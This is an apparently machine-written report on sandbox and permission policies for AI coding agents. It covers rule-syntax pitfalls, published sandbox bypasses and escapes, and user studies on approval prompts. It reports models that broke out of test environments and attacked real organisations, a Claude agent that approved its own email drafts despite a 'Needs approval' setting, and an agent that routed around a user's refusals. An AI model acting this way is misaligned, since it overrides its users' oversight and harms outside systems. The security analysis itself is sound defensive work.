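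A pattern's meaning can also depend on whether the rule allows or denies access. In an allow rule, `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` folder at the top of the working folder, but in a deny rule it covers every folder named `src` at any depth. This design is cautious, but someone who learned the pattern from one kind of rule would misread it in the other.

A leading slash is more dangerous. In the sandbox's lists, `/home/dev/.ssh` is an absolute path, as it is almost everywhere else in computing. In a permission rule, a single leading slash makes the path relative to the folder that belongs to the settings file, and an absolute path needs two slashes. If the developer wrote `Read(/home/dev/.ssh/**)` in the personal settings file, Claude Code would apply the rule to a nonexistent folder inside `~/.claude`. The rule would not protect the login keys, and the agent's ordinary work would not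 reveal the mistake.

Some rules look valid but never match a file. Claude Code accepts a deny rule such as `Write(docs/**)` but ignores it when deciding whether to allow an edit, because it checks edits against `Edit` and `Read` rules. A developer who wants to block writes to `docs` has to use `Edit(docs/**)` instead. Claude Code also accepts path rules for its search tools without applying them.

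On Linux, a Codex rule can also have a different effect from what its pattern suggests. A profile can deny access to every file whose name ends in `.env`, where passwords are often stored. Codex may have to find the matching files before the sandbox starts, and the developer sets how many folder levels it searches. It would not find a `.env` file below that depth.

### Rules from several files

A reader also needs to know which other files exist. Claude Code combines settings from an organisation, the command line, the user and two files in the project. For a setting with a single value, it uses the value from the highest-ranking source. Anthropic explains that lists mostly merge instead, so each file can add entries but cannot remove those from another file. A developer who disagrees with an allow rule in the team's file cannot use a personal file to delete it, but can override it there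 with a deny rule, because deny rules take precedence whichever file they are in. Claude Code's status screen lists the files it loaded but does not show which file supplied each setting.

Because the lists are merged, a developer can also add to an organisation's list of folders that sandboxed commands may write to. The organisation can lock some lists, such as allowed domains, to prevent this, but Anthropic notes that the list of writable folders has no such lock. In Cursor, by contrast, the project's file takes priority over the user's, team rules take priority over both, and local files can't weaken the team rules.

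Coding agents add some rules when users approve requests. If a user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies throughout the repository. Approving a host in the same way saves a rule that lets both the fetching tool and the sandbox reach it. OpenAI describes a similar feature that writes command rules to the user's Codex folder. The policy therefore grows during ordinary work and may differ from anything a person deliberately wrote.

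Rules in a settings file may also not load. Claude Code ignores a project's allow rules until the user agrees to trust the folder, though deny rules apply at once. Its settings must be in strict JSON, a data format that doesn't allow extra commas. If a file is broken, the user sees a warning in an interactive session, but in an unattended run Claude Code skips a broken personal file and continues. In the running example, one stray comma would remove every rule, including the lines that turn the sandbox on and make Claude Code exit if the sandbox is missing. SELinux would have reported a comparable mistake when compiling the policy.

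The effect of a settings file can also depend on the software version. Before Claude Code 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn the retry outside the sandbox back on after the user had turned it off, so the example above would have been weaker on an older version.

None of these sandboxes covers everything the agent does. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and their child processes. Hooks (commands the user sets to run automatically) and local MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools) have the user's full access. OpenAI's permission profiles also exclude MCP servers, as well as browser control. If the developer in the running example installed an MCP server that read files, the sandbox would not stop that server from reading the login keys.

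### Broad permissions in public repositories

The best count so far of what people put in coding agents' settings files comes from Kapner and colleagues, who scanned 2,660 setups. Each setup is a public GitHub repository with at least two kinds of agent component, such as settings and packaged instructions.

The study found broad execution grants in 67 setups (2.5%). These grants let the agent run any shell command, or anything through a program that can itself run code, without asking. One example is `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program. Only 533 of the setups had settings or hooks in which such a grant could appear, and 12.6% of those had one.

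Broad preapproval also appeared in the skills of 101 setups (3.8%). A skill is a set of instructions for a particular task and may come with scripts. In Claude Code, a skill's `allowed-tools` field lists tools that the agent may use without asking while it handles the current request. Despite its name, the field doesn't limit the agent to those tools, and the user's ask and deny rules still apply. Three setups had both kinds of broad preapproval, so 165 (6.2%) had at least one.

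These counts show what the settings files declare and don't measure intent or harm. A broad grant matters much less inside a well-configured sandbox, but a reader of the repository often cannot tell whether there is one, because the developer may have turned it on in their personal settings. Claude Code also ignores the project's grants if the user has never trusted the folder.

The sample was also not random. The researchers found repositories through GitHub topics, mentions in project descriptions, public lists and plugin marketplaces, all of which favour people who advertise their agent tools. Private company settings could be better or worse. The researchers left out confidence intervals because the sample was not random, and the 6.2% figure is not an estimate of the share of all agent users with risky settings.

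### A wildcard that two programs misread

The wildcard rule that the scanner misread is better evidence than the percentages that these rules are hard to interpret. The rule covers the file-search command `find`, and the scanner treated it as permission to run any command. But Claude Code still prompts the user for approval before `find` runs another command or deletes or writes a file, even when a wildcard rule covers it. Anthropic's documentation describes this exception, but the rule itself doesn't show it.

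The researchers' checking script downloaded the flagged repositories again and independently applied the same definitions. It confirmed 8,435 of the 8,547 findings it could evaluate. It could not catch this error because the same team had written both programs with the same understanding of the rule. The researchers found the error when they compared their definitions with the documentation.

Of the 62 withdrawn findings, 36 were in settings and 26 in skills. A single misunderstood exception had inflated the number of setups with broad execution grants by almost a quarter, from 67 to 83.

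This is good evidence that the text of a rule can mislead people who study such rules professionally. But it covers only one rule and one team, so it gives no error rate for ordinary developers and does not suggest that the broad permissions in the remaining 165 setups were mistakes. The researchers also thought the rule was less safe than it was. A developer who made the same mistake would avoid the rule and lose only some convenience. The slash in `Read(/home/dev/.ssh/**)` is more worrying because the rule protects less than the developer who wrote it thinks. No study has measured how often people make that mistake.

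The exception for `find` also shows why these languages may keep getting harder to read. Anthropic made the wildcard safer by adding an exception that does not appear in the rule's text. Each such fix blocks a dangerous command without requiring edits to settings files, but readers must know about it to understand what the rule allows. The researchers have not exhaustively tested the remaining permission patterns, so their corrected count may still contain similar misreadings.

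## Published agent sandbox failures and their causes

The misread wildcard shows that specialists can get a rule wrong, but there are few public reports of agents getting past a sandbox. Nobody has traced any of the failures described here to a person misunderstanding a policy language. Some came from defects in the software that enforces the sandbox, and others from mistakes in setting up test environments. The companies have published little about those setups, so a confusing policy could still have caused one of those mistakes.

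### An empty list that opened the network

Claude Code's sandbox relies on sandbox-runtime, a library that Anthropic also publishes separately. Users give the library a list of allowed domains. According to the documentation, an empty list meant no network access, but the software let sandboxed programs connect to any host. The fault is listed as CVE-2025-66479 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Tenable's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reproduces the official description, which attributes it to "a bug in sandboxing logic".

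The code checked whether the list had any entries to decide both whether to start the proxy that lets approved traffic through and whether to restrict the network at all. An empty list required no proxy, but the code also dropped the restriction. In the running example, the sandbox would have worked as long as the package registry was on the list. If the developer had deleted that entry to make the tests run offline, the agent could have contacted any host.

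A GitHub user, bendrucker, reported the problem on 18 November 2025, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) includes Anthropic's thanks for the report. Anthropic fixed the library on 24 November, in version 0.0.16, and Claude Code on 26 November, in version 2.0.55. After the fix, any network setting turned on the restriction, and the proxy started only if there were domains to allow. The CVE record followed on 4 December.

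The official severity score is 1.8 out of 10 (low). Tenable also lists a score of 10 (critical) under an older version of the scoring system. Neither score fits an agent very well. The official score is for an attacker who already has a privileged account on the machine and leaks little data, but a prompt injection needs only some text that the model will read. The older score is based on a remote attacker with no account and no loss of confidential data, although a hijacked agent could have sent out login keys.

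Aonan Guan, a security researcher, reported the flaw separately on 21 November. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Guan complains that teams with this configuration had no way to know that the sandbox was effectively off between 20 October and 26 November, and got no notice afterwards. Anthropic had assigned the CVE to the library, which many Claude Code users had never heard of. The Claude Code release note mentioned a fix to the proxy's handling of host names but not a security problem. According to Guan, Anthropic declined to issue a separate CVE for Claude Code because the root cause was in the library.

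Anthropic's reply to SecurityWeek dealt with a different flaw, reported by Guan in April 2026, which let programs reach hosts that were not on the allowlist because two pieces of software could parse the same host name differently. Anthropic said its own team had already found the flaw and shipped a fix on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. Guan objected that the flaw had no CVE and did not appear in the release notes. *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports no confirmed exploitation.

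### Why the empty list was not the user's mistake

A user who wrote an empty list to block network access had understood the documentation correctly. The software failed to enforce a correct policy, so this was an implementation defect. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, likewise classes it as a "protection mechanism failure". Listing one harmless domain would have avoided the problem, but users would not expect to have to loosen a policy to get it enforced.

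This judgement depends on the documentation. If Anthropic had documented that an empty list meant no restriction, the same behaviour would have been an obscure feature of the language, and a user who set an empty list to close the network would have misconfigured the sandbox.

Empty values invite this kind of mistake because they can mean "allow nothing" or "nothing has been set", which have opposite effects in a network policy. OpenAI's documentation for Codex is similarly unclear about profiles with no list of domains. An allowlist normally blocks whatever it omits, but here an empty allowlist, the strictest possible, blocked nothing. A policy language could require a word such as "none" for a closed network and reject an empty list. That might also have prevented the defect, since the programmers would have had to handle "none" separately, but this is a guess.

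### Security tests with an open internet connection

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must break into the machines of a made-up company and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, a security-testing company, built such exercises for several AI developers. In some of them, the machines could reach the internet, and models attacked real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of these cases. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blames this on a misunderstanding with Irregular and writes that neither company knew about the connection. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own on 21 July 2026. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that six had led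 to unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, but found no other case as serious. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly. The models' behavior helps explain the attacks, but Anthropic still attributes the open connection to a misconfiguration and believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

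Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the company had unintentionally made internet access available. It also describes another mistake in one exercise, where Irregular's engineers invented a company name that turned out to match a real domain. The model's instructions included the internal addresses of its target, but in a handful of runs it went after the real domain instead. Irregular puts such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The name explains why that organisation became a target, but Anthropic's other incidents happened in different exercises, so the factor they share is the open internet connection.

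Meta and Google had similar incidents. According to CTV News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who blamed an error in the sandbox's setup. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that Irregular said the cause was the same as in the other labs' incidents. Google said that Irregular had since changed its testing processes.

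None of these accounts identifies the setting or rule that left the connection open, so outsiders cannot tell whether a confusing policy language contributed. The problem may have been more basic, since a source told Sabin that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. If one side expected an open network and the other a closed one, even a clear policy would have been wrong for one of them. But Irregular calls the access unintentional, so it probably did not expect an open network.

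The limit was written down only in Anthropic's prompts, which stated that there was no internet access. This was a claim about the sandbox rather than an instruction, and it was false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that configuration before every evaluation and to phrase limits in prompts as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet.

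The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its tests, and agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unsanctioned actions. ComplexDiscovery reports that no model escaped its sandbox, so this was not a sandbox failure. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet, which the institute considers a potential contributing cause.

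### OpenAI's two escapes

The breach that prompted Anthropic's review had a different cause, an implementation defect that a clearer policy language would not have prevented. In July 2026, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced security improvements on 18 August. On 20 September, another agent reached the internet, the first such case OpenAI had reported since the improvements (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again and published the cause on 25 September.

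An OpenAI agent was training on a search task in a sandbox that was supposed to send its web traffic to a stored, offline copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates host names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI called this "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". Its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring did raise an alert within 15 minutes, according to 吴's *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. A human review began three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours.

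OpenAI identified the part that failed, but the published explanation does not settle whether someone had left DNS out of the rules, which would be a misconfiguration, or the filter failed to apply a rule it had been given, which would be a defect. 吴 describes the filtering as insufficient and reports that OpenAI responded by adding blocks at two separate layers, which fits a missing rule slightly better.

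If a rule was missing, the cause could have been a limited understanding of networks rather than an obscure policy language. Someone who thinks of internet access as web traffic may not realise that looking up a host name also sends data out. A seccomp filter that does not cover io_uring has a similar gap.

### Causes of the published cases

| Case | Intended limit | Actual limit | Cause | How it was discovered |
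|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty domain list in Claude Code's sandbox, fixed November 2025 | No network access | None; any host | Software | A GitHub user reported it |
| Host-name flaw in Claude Code's sandbox, fixed March 2026 | Listed hosts only | Some unlisted hosts also reachable | Software | Anthropic's security team found it; Guan also reported it |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular, January 2026 onwards | No internet access | Open internet | Setup | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI's July disclosure |
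| Meta's and Google's tests with Irregular, 2026 | No internet access | Open internet | Setup | Irregular notified the labs in late July |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolated test environment | Internet reachable through a vulnerability | Software | OpenAI discovered the attack under way |
| OpenAI's search agent, September 2026 | Offline copy of the web | An outside chatbot reachable through DNS | Setup or software | Automatic monitoring raised an alert |

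No case has "language" or "documentation" as its known cause. The empty-list case comes closest to a documentation problem, because the documentation didn't match the software's behaviour. But the documentation described the safe behaviour that users wanted, and Anthropic changed the software to match it.

### How far these cases generalise

Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's tests all had the same problem with Irregular's environments, so the six rows represent only five separate causes. Suppose that none of the five involved a policy language and that they were a random sample of all agent sandbox failures. Language could still be the cause of up to about 45% of failures, because a sample of five would then miss it about one time in twenty:

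(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05

The sample is also far from random, because CVE records cover faults in products, not badly written policies on one person's machine. If a developer leaves a slash out of a deny rule and exposes the login keys, nobody files a CVE. Vulnerability databases would therefore contain few policy language errors even if they were very common.

The companies' own reports have a different bias. They come from a few developers of advanced models, and each began with an agent reaching an outside system, so a sandbox opening that no agent uses may go unreported. Such openings could be much more common than incidents, since only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to unauthorised access.

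Anthropic also searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, which could reveal failures that had not affected any outside system. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find "various" misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This suggests that setup errors are more common than breakouts, at least in one company's tests. But Anthropic gives no count and does not describe the misconfigurations, so some could be policies that the people who wrote them misread.

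Researchers could examine the Android rules that device makers loosened, but the policies for these test environments are private, so outsiders cannot check them for policy-language errors.

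## Rules that users write for agents in plain language

Rules made of a few everyday words don't require users to learn a notation, as label rules, system-call filters and settings files do. If difficult notation causes bad policies, these rules should be much safer. In August 2026, Yan tested such rules with people from outside the software industry. Participants who wrote rules let more unwanted actions through than those who had to approve every action.

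### How a consequence rule decides

A consequence rule sets permissions for a kind of outcome rather than for a command or file path. In Yan's study, users chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of outcome: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

An agent acts on other services through tools, which are operations such as "send email". Yan built a proxy that sits between the agent and a service and applies the rules in this order:

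1. When the agent connects to the service, a language model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs. It then labels the tool with the kinds of action it can perform and the sensitive data it handles.
2. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy looks up the tool's labels and finds the user's rules for them. If several rules match, the most restrictive one wins.
3. The proxy forwards the call, asks the user or blocks the call. It also asks if no rule matches or the model was unsure of its labels.

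According to Anthropic, the owner of a company's Claude account can already set groups of tools, such as read-only tools and tools that write or delete, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked".

### Errors in mapping tools to consequences

Users do not see how the model labels the tools, but a wrong label can make a correct rule fail. Yan had three people label 120 tools by hand, then used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to measure the model's accuracy. The model chose exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0% of the tools and got the main action right for 90.0%. The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on a typical selection.

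Missing a secondary label can matter as much as missing the main one. If a tool mainly edits records but can also delete them, and the model labels it only as editing, a "never" rule for deletion won't apply. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action and found that the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but the model was confident about most of its mistakes. These failures are implementation defects, and Yan concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

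Even accurate labels work badly for general-purpose tools, because they describe what a tool can do rather than what a particular call will do. In the running example, the agent does most of its work through a shell, which can read, delete or send almost anything. If the developer chose "never" for private information, the proxy would block every shell command, including those that run the tests. "Allow" would let the agent read the login keys, and "ask" would produce a prompt for every command.

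The mapper's errors did not affect Yan's experiment with users, because the researcher assigned every action to its category in advance.

### One simulated day, three designs

In the experiment, 113 participants supervised an assistant through a scripted day that included an airport trip. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, and seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the request. The four categories covered 13 of the actions:

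| Category | Required by the task | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Spend money | Book a $35 airport ride | Buy $12 travel insurance; buy a $25 lounge pass |
| Send or publish | Reply to a dinner host; message a roommate; invite a colleague to a meeting | Call the airport; post publicly about the trip |
| Delete | Bin a promotional email; delete a duplicate itinerary | Permanently delete an old work timesheet |
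| Access private information | None | Read bank transactions; read private messages |

The other five actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, were all required.

One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote one rule for each category before the day began, and the five actions outside the categories ran automatically.

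| Measure | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Mean time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, though the reduction in total time could have been due to chance. All three groups completed nearly all the required actions.

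Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group only, which could have biased the comparison. The gaps were larger among the participants recruited before this change, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of those participants wrote rules.

### How the overreach got through

The rules group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". With 35 participants and seven overreach actions each, the assistant attempted overreach 245 times in this group:

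| Rule | Overreach attempts | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran (90%), and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The rules group's weak protection came from how its participants answered the prompts. If they had approved each action as often as the group that saw every prompt, only about 81 of the 199 actions would have run, and they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the other group's 59.6%.

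Some of the difference in approval rates could be a selection effect. Participants who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the remaining prompts went to people who may have been more permissive. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even counting the attempts that "never" rules blocked, 60% of the 245 overreach attempts ran, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve each action.

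Yan's data do not show why people who had written rules approved more. They may have assumed that anything still reaching them was acceptable because they had set limits in advance. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so those with the weakest protection had no sense that it was weaker.

### Reluctance to commit to a rule

Participants chose from three buttons, labelled "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never", and the page explained what each would do, so confusing syntax is unlikely to explain these results. The problem was that most participants chose "Ask me first", which put off the decision.

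Even people with firm preferences often avoided setting a firm rule. Before the simulated day, each participant judged two examples in every category. In 22 cases, a participant in the rules group answered "automatically" to both examples or "never" to both, but they chose the matching rule in only 11 of these cases. Preferences also sometimes changed when participants were prompted. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule covered an action to which the participant had earlier said "never", and the participant approved the action in 24 of them. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule that settles future decisions.

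But the four categories were also too coarse to express what a sensible user would want. If the user had chosen "allow" for spending, the agent would have bought the insurance and the lounge pass, while "never" would have left the traveller without a ride. Choosing "never" for everything would have blocked all the overreach, but also six of the 11 required actions. For three of the four categories, only "ask" could produce the right result, and only if the user then answered well. A more expressive language could have allowed a ride of up to $40 and refused other purchases.

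Private information was the exception, because "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach without interfering with the task. Even so, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and 10 chose "never". "Ask" was a reasonable choice, since they didn't know what would come up that day. Yan's experiment had no group with narrower rules, so we can't tell whether participants were reluctant to commit or lacked suitable options.

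People may be more willing to decide in advance when they are answering a specific request. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people whether a future assistant could share particular pieces of data. Participants could answer yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or ask to be consulted next time. They made about 45% of their answers permanent, while only 19% of the rules in Yan's study settled anything in advance. The comparison is loose, because Wu and colleagues told participants that they were training the assistant to decide for them.

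Many of those permanent answers were bad. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time and chose "always" 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues also built a model that predicted people's answers with 85.1% accuracy. Such a model could reduce the number of prompts, but it will tend to repeat any over-permissive answers it learns from.

### Plain words can be obscure

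An "ask" rule does not specify what it will allow, because that depends on how the user answers later, perhaps while busy with something else. The experiment did not test whether participants understood this before they chose. Yan suspects that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never", and suggests that the software show users examples of the prompts each rule would cause.

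An agent may also act without asking, even when the user's settings require approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents by changing their permission settings and giving them tasks. When the researchers set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created a draft without asking. It appeared to have approved the action itself, and when questioned, it claimed to have inferred permission from the user's request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. At the time, the only way they found to prevent it was to block the tool. Anthropic's help page now refers users to separate instructions for making Claude ask before each use of a tool.

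If "Needs approval" was supposed to mean approval by a person, this was an implementation defect. If a model's approval was meant to count, the setting worked as designed but its name was misleading. A user could not have known which was intended from the label alone.

### How software practitioners decide

Yan's participants had no professional background in software, unlike most people who run coding agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their use of agents. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

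Almost half the interviewees said they understood their agents' behaviour only partly or not at all, while 73.0% of the survey respondents claimed a full understanding. Both figures are self-reported, and people often overrate what they know. The interviewees were mostly confident only about what they could see, such as changed files and logs. They were less sure how the agent chose its actions, when it would ask for permission and where their data went. In the survey, 62.6% had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed to be doing.

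Practitioners judged permission requests by their risk, their scope, their fit with the task, and where the agent was running. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, while 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data. A single rule can satisfy the first preference but violate the second. In the running example, read-only access to the home folder includes access to the login keys.

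Practitioners seem more willing than Yan's participants to set limits beforehand. About half (50.5%) restricted their agents in advance through configuration or written instructions, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. But a limit can still allow much more than the task requires. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed others too.

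After another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues argue that users need a way to rule out an entire approach as well as a single action. Consequence rules could help, because a "never" rule for deletion would apply to every tool that the mapper had correctly labelled as able to delete.

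The survey relied on volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, and on their own reports of what they did. For example, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, but data from actual use suggest that fewer do.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to permission prompts as they accumulate. Of the practitioners, 33.6% told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

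Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid testers by including one prompt in each session that showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

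Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with that reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Still, the measured rate of 13.6% would have to be very biased for the true rate to be acceptable.

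Fatigue does not explain Yan's result. The group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach, and the session took about 11 minutes. "Ask" rules could cause fatigue too over weeks of use, but nobody has tested this.

Many approval prompts also give the user little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For instance, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

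Better prompts can help, but they take more time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and sending is part of the task, so neither an ordinary prompt nor a rule about sending would reveal the problem.

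In an experiment with 80 participants, people using an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Approvals fell to 24.2% when the prompt repeated the user's original restriction and showed where the file to be sent came from and what sending it would do. A plain chronological log of the same events lowered approvals to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the facts, and the remaining difference could be chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest prompt and 16 with the ordinary one. A developer who sees hundreds of prompts a day is unlikely to spend 33 seconds on each.

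Many people instead write a rule that stops the prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. It puts the share with a rule allowing any shell command at 5%, and the share with a rule allowing a program that can run arbitrary code, such as Python, at a further 43%. Anthropic's post does not specify whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. On the second, lower reading, about 24% of active users had such a broad rule, nearly twice the 12.6% that Kapner and colleagues found among public setups that had a place for one. People tired of prompts can therefore write an over-permissive policy even if they know what the rule means.

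A sandbox also reduces prompts, since commands inside it can run without approval. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and some interviewees paid less attention to requests there. But as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out, automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. In the running example, if the file rules leave the login keys readable and the developer trusts the sandbox enough to stop reading prompts, nothing protects the keys.

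## Sandbox and access policies written by language models

When people stop reading permission prompts, they rely on the sandbox policy, which a language model might be able to write. One developer in *Playing in the Sandbox* had ChatGPT write a seccomp filter, but the filter was too permissive. Researchers have since tested models on hundreds of policies, mostly in application access languages, which are used to specify whether a program's user may see or change a particular record.

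Most of these tests use one of three languages. Rego is the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent, Cedar has rules that permit or forbid actions, and OpenFGA works out access from relationships, such as who owns a document. None of these languages confines a running process, so the error rates from these tests apply to sandbox policies only to the extent that turning an intention into rules is the same task in both cases.

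### A valid policy can still be wrong

The process usually has four steps:

1. A person supplies the intention, as a sentence, a list of example requests, or an application's code and documentation.
2. The model writes a policy.
3. A validator, a program that comes with the policy language, checks the policy's syntax and sometimes whether the names in it exist. If it reports errors, the model tries to fix them.
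4. A test program sends requests to the policy and compares its decisions with the intended ones.

The validator checks only that the policy is valid, meaning that the software can load and apply it. The tests check whether the policy is also correct, so that it allows and denies what its author intended.

Suppose the intention is "agents may read files in their own project", and a model writes this in Rego:

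```
package files

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.subject.role == "agent"
  input.action == "read"
  input.resource.type == "project_file"
}
```

The policy denies every request by default and allows a request if all three conditions hold. A validator would accept this policy, but the model's output omits the restriction in the words "their own". The rule needs a fourth condition, `input.resource.project == input.subject.project`.

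| Test request | Intended decision | Policy's decision |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads a file in its own project | Allow | Allow |
| An agent reads a login key | Refuse | Refuse |
| An agent reads a file in another project | Refuse | Allow |

Someone who tried only the first two requests would conclude that the policy works.

*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025), an early study, found the same gap between validity and correctness in policies that GPT-4 wrote for Amazon's cloud services. When GPT-4 worked from lists of requests to allow or refuse, all 100 policies had correct syntax, but on average a policy decided only 83.82% of its own listed requests correctly. GPT-4 also wrote policies from loose descriptions of 47 existing ones. Most of these allowed some requests that the original refused and refused some that it allowed.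 The researchers found them too broad and blamed the imprecise descriptions. GPT-4 did much better when an engineer wrote the requirements in a structured notation, but doing that is already much of the work of writing a policy.

Testing can never fully establish whether a policy matches the natural-language sentence it is meant to implement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines a correct policy as one that agrees with the sentence on every possible request, and notes that nobody can check this directly because natural language is ambiguous.

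### Conditions that the model left out

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) measured how often Claude makes mistakes like the one in the Rego example. They used 372 access rules in English from a research dataset called ACRE, but do not say which version of Claude they tested.

In the baseline, Claude received each rule in a single prompt asking for valid Rego that refuses by default and keeps the rule's meaning. The proposed method first splits the rule into parts, such as the person, the action and any condition. Claude then writes the policy using a fixed list of permitted names, with up to three rounds of corrections. Two further checks search the English rule for words about ownership ("their own records") or status ("pending") and flag the policy if it lacks a matching condition.

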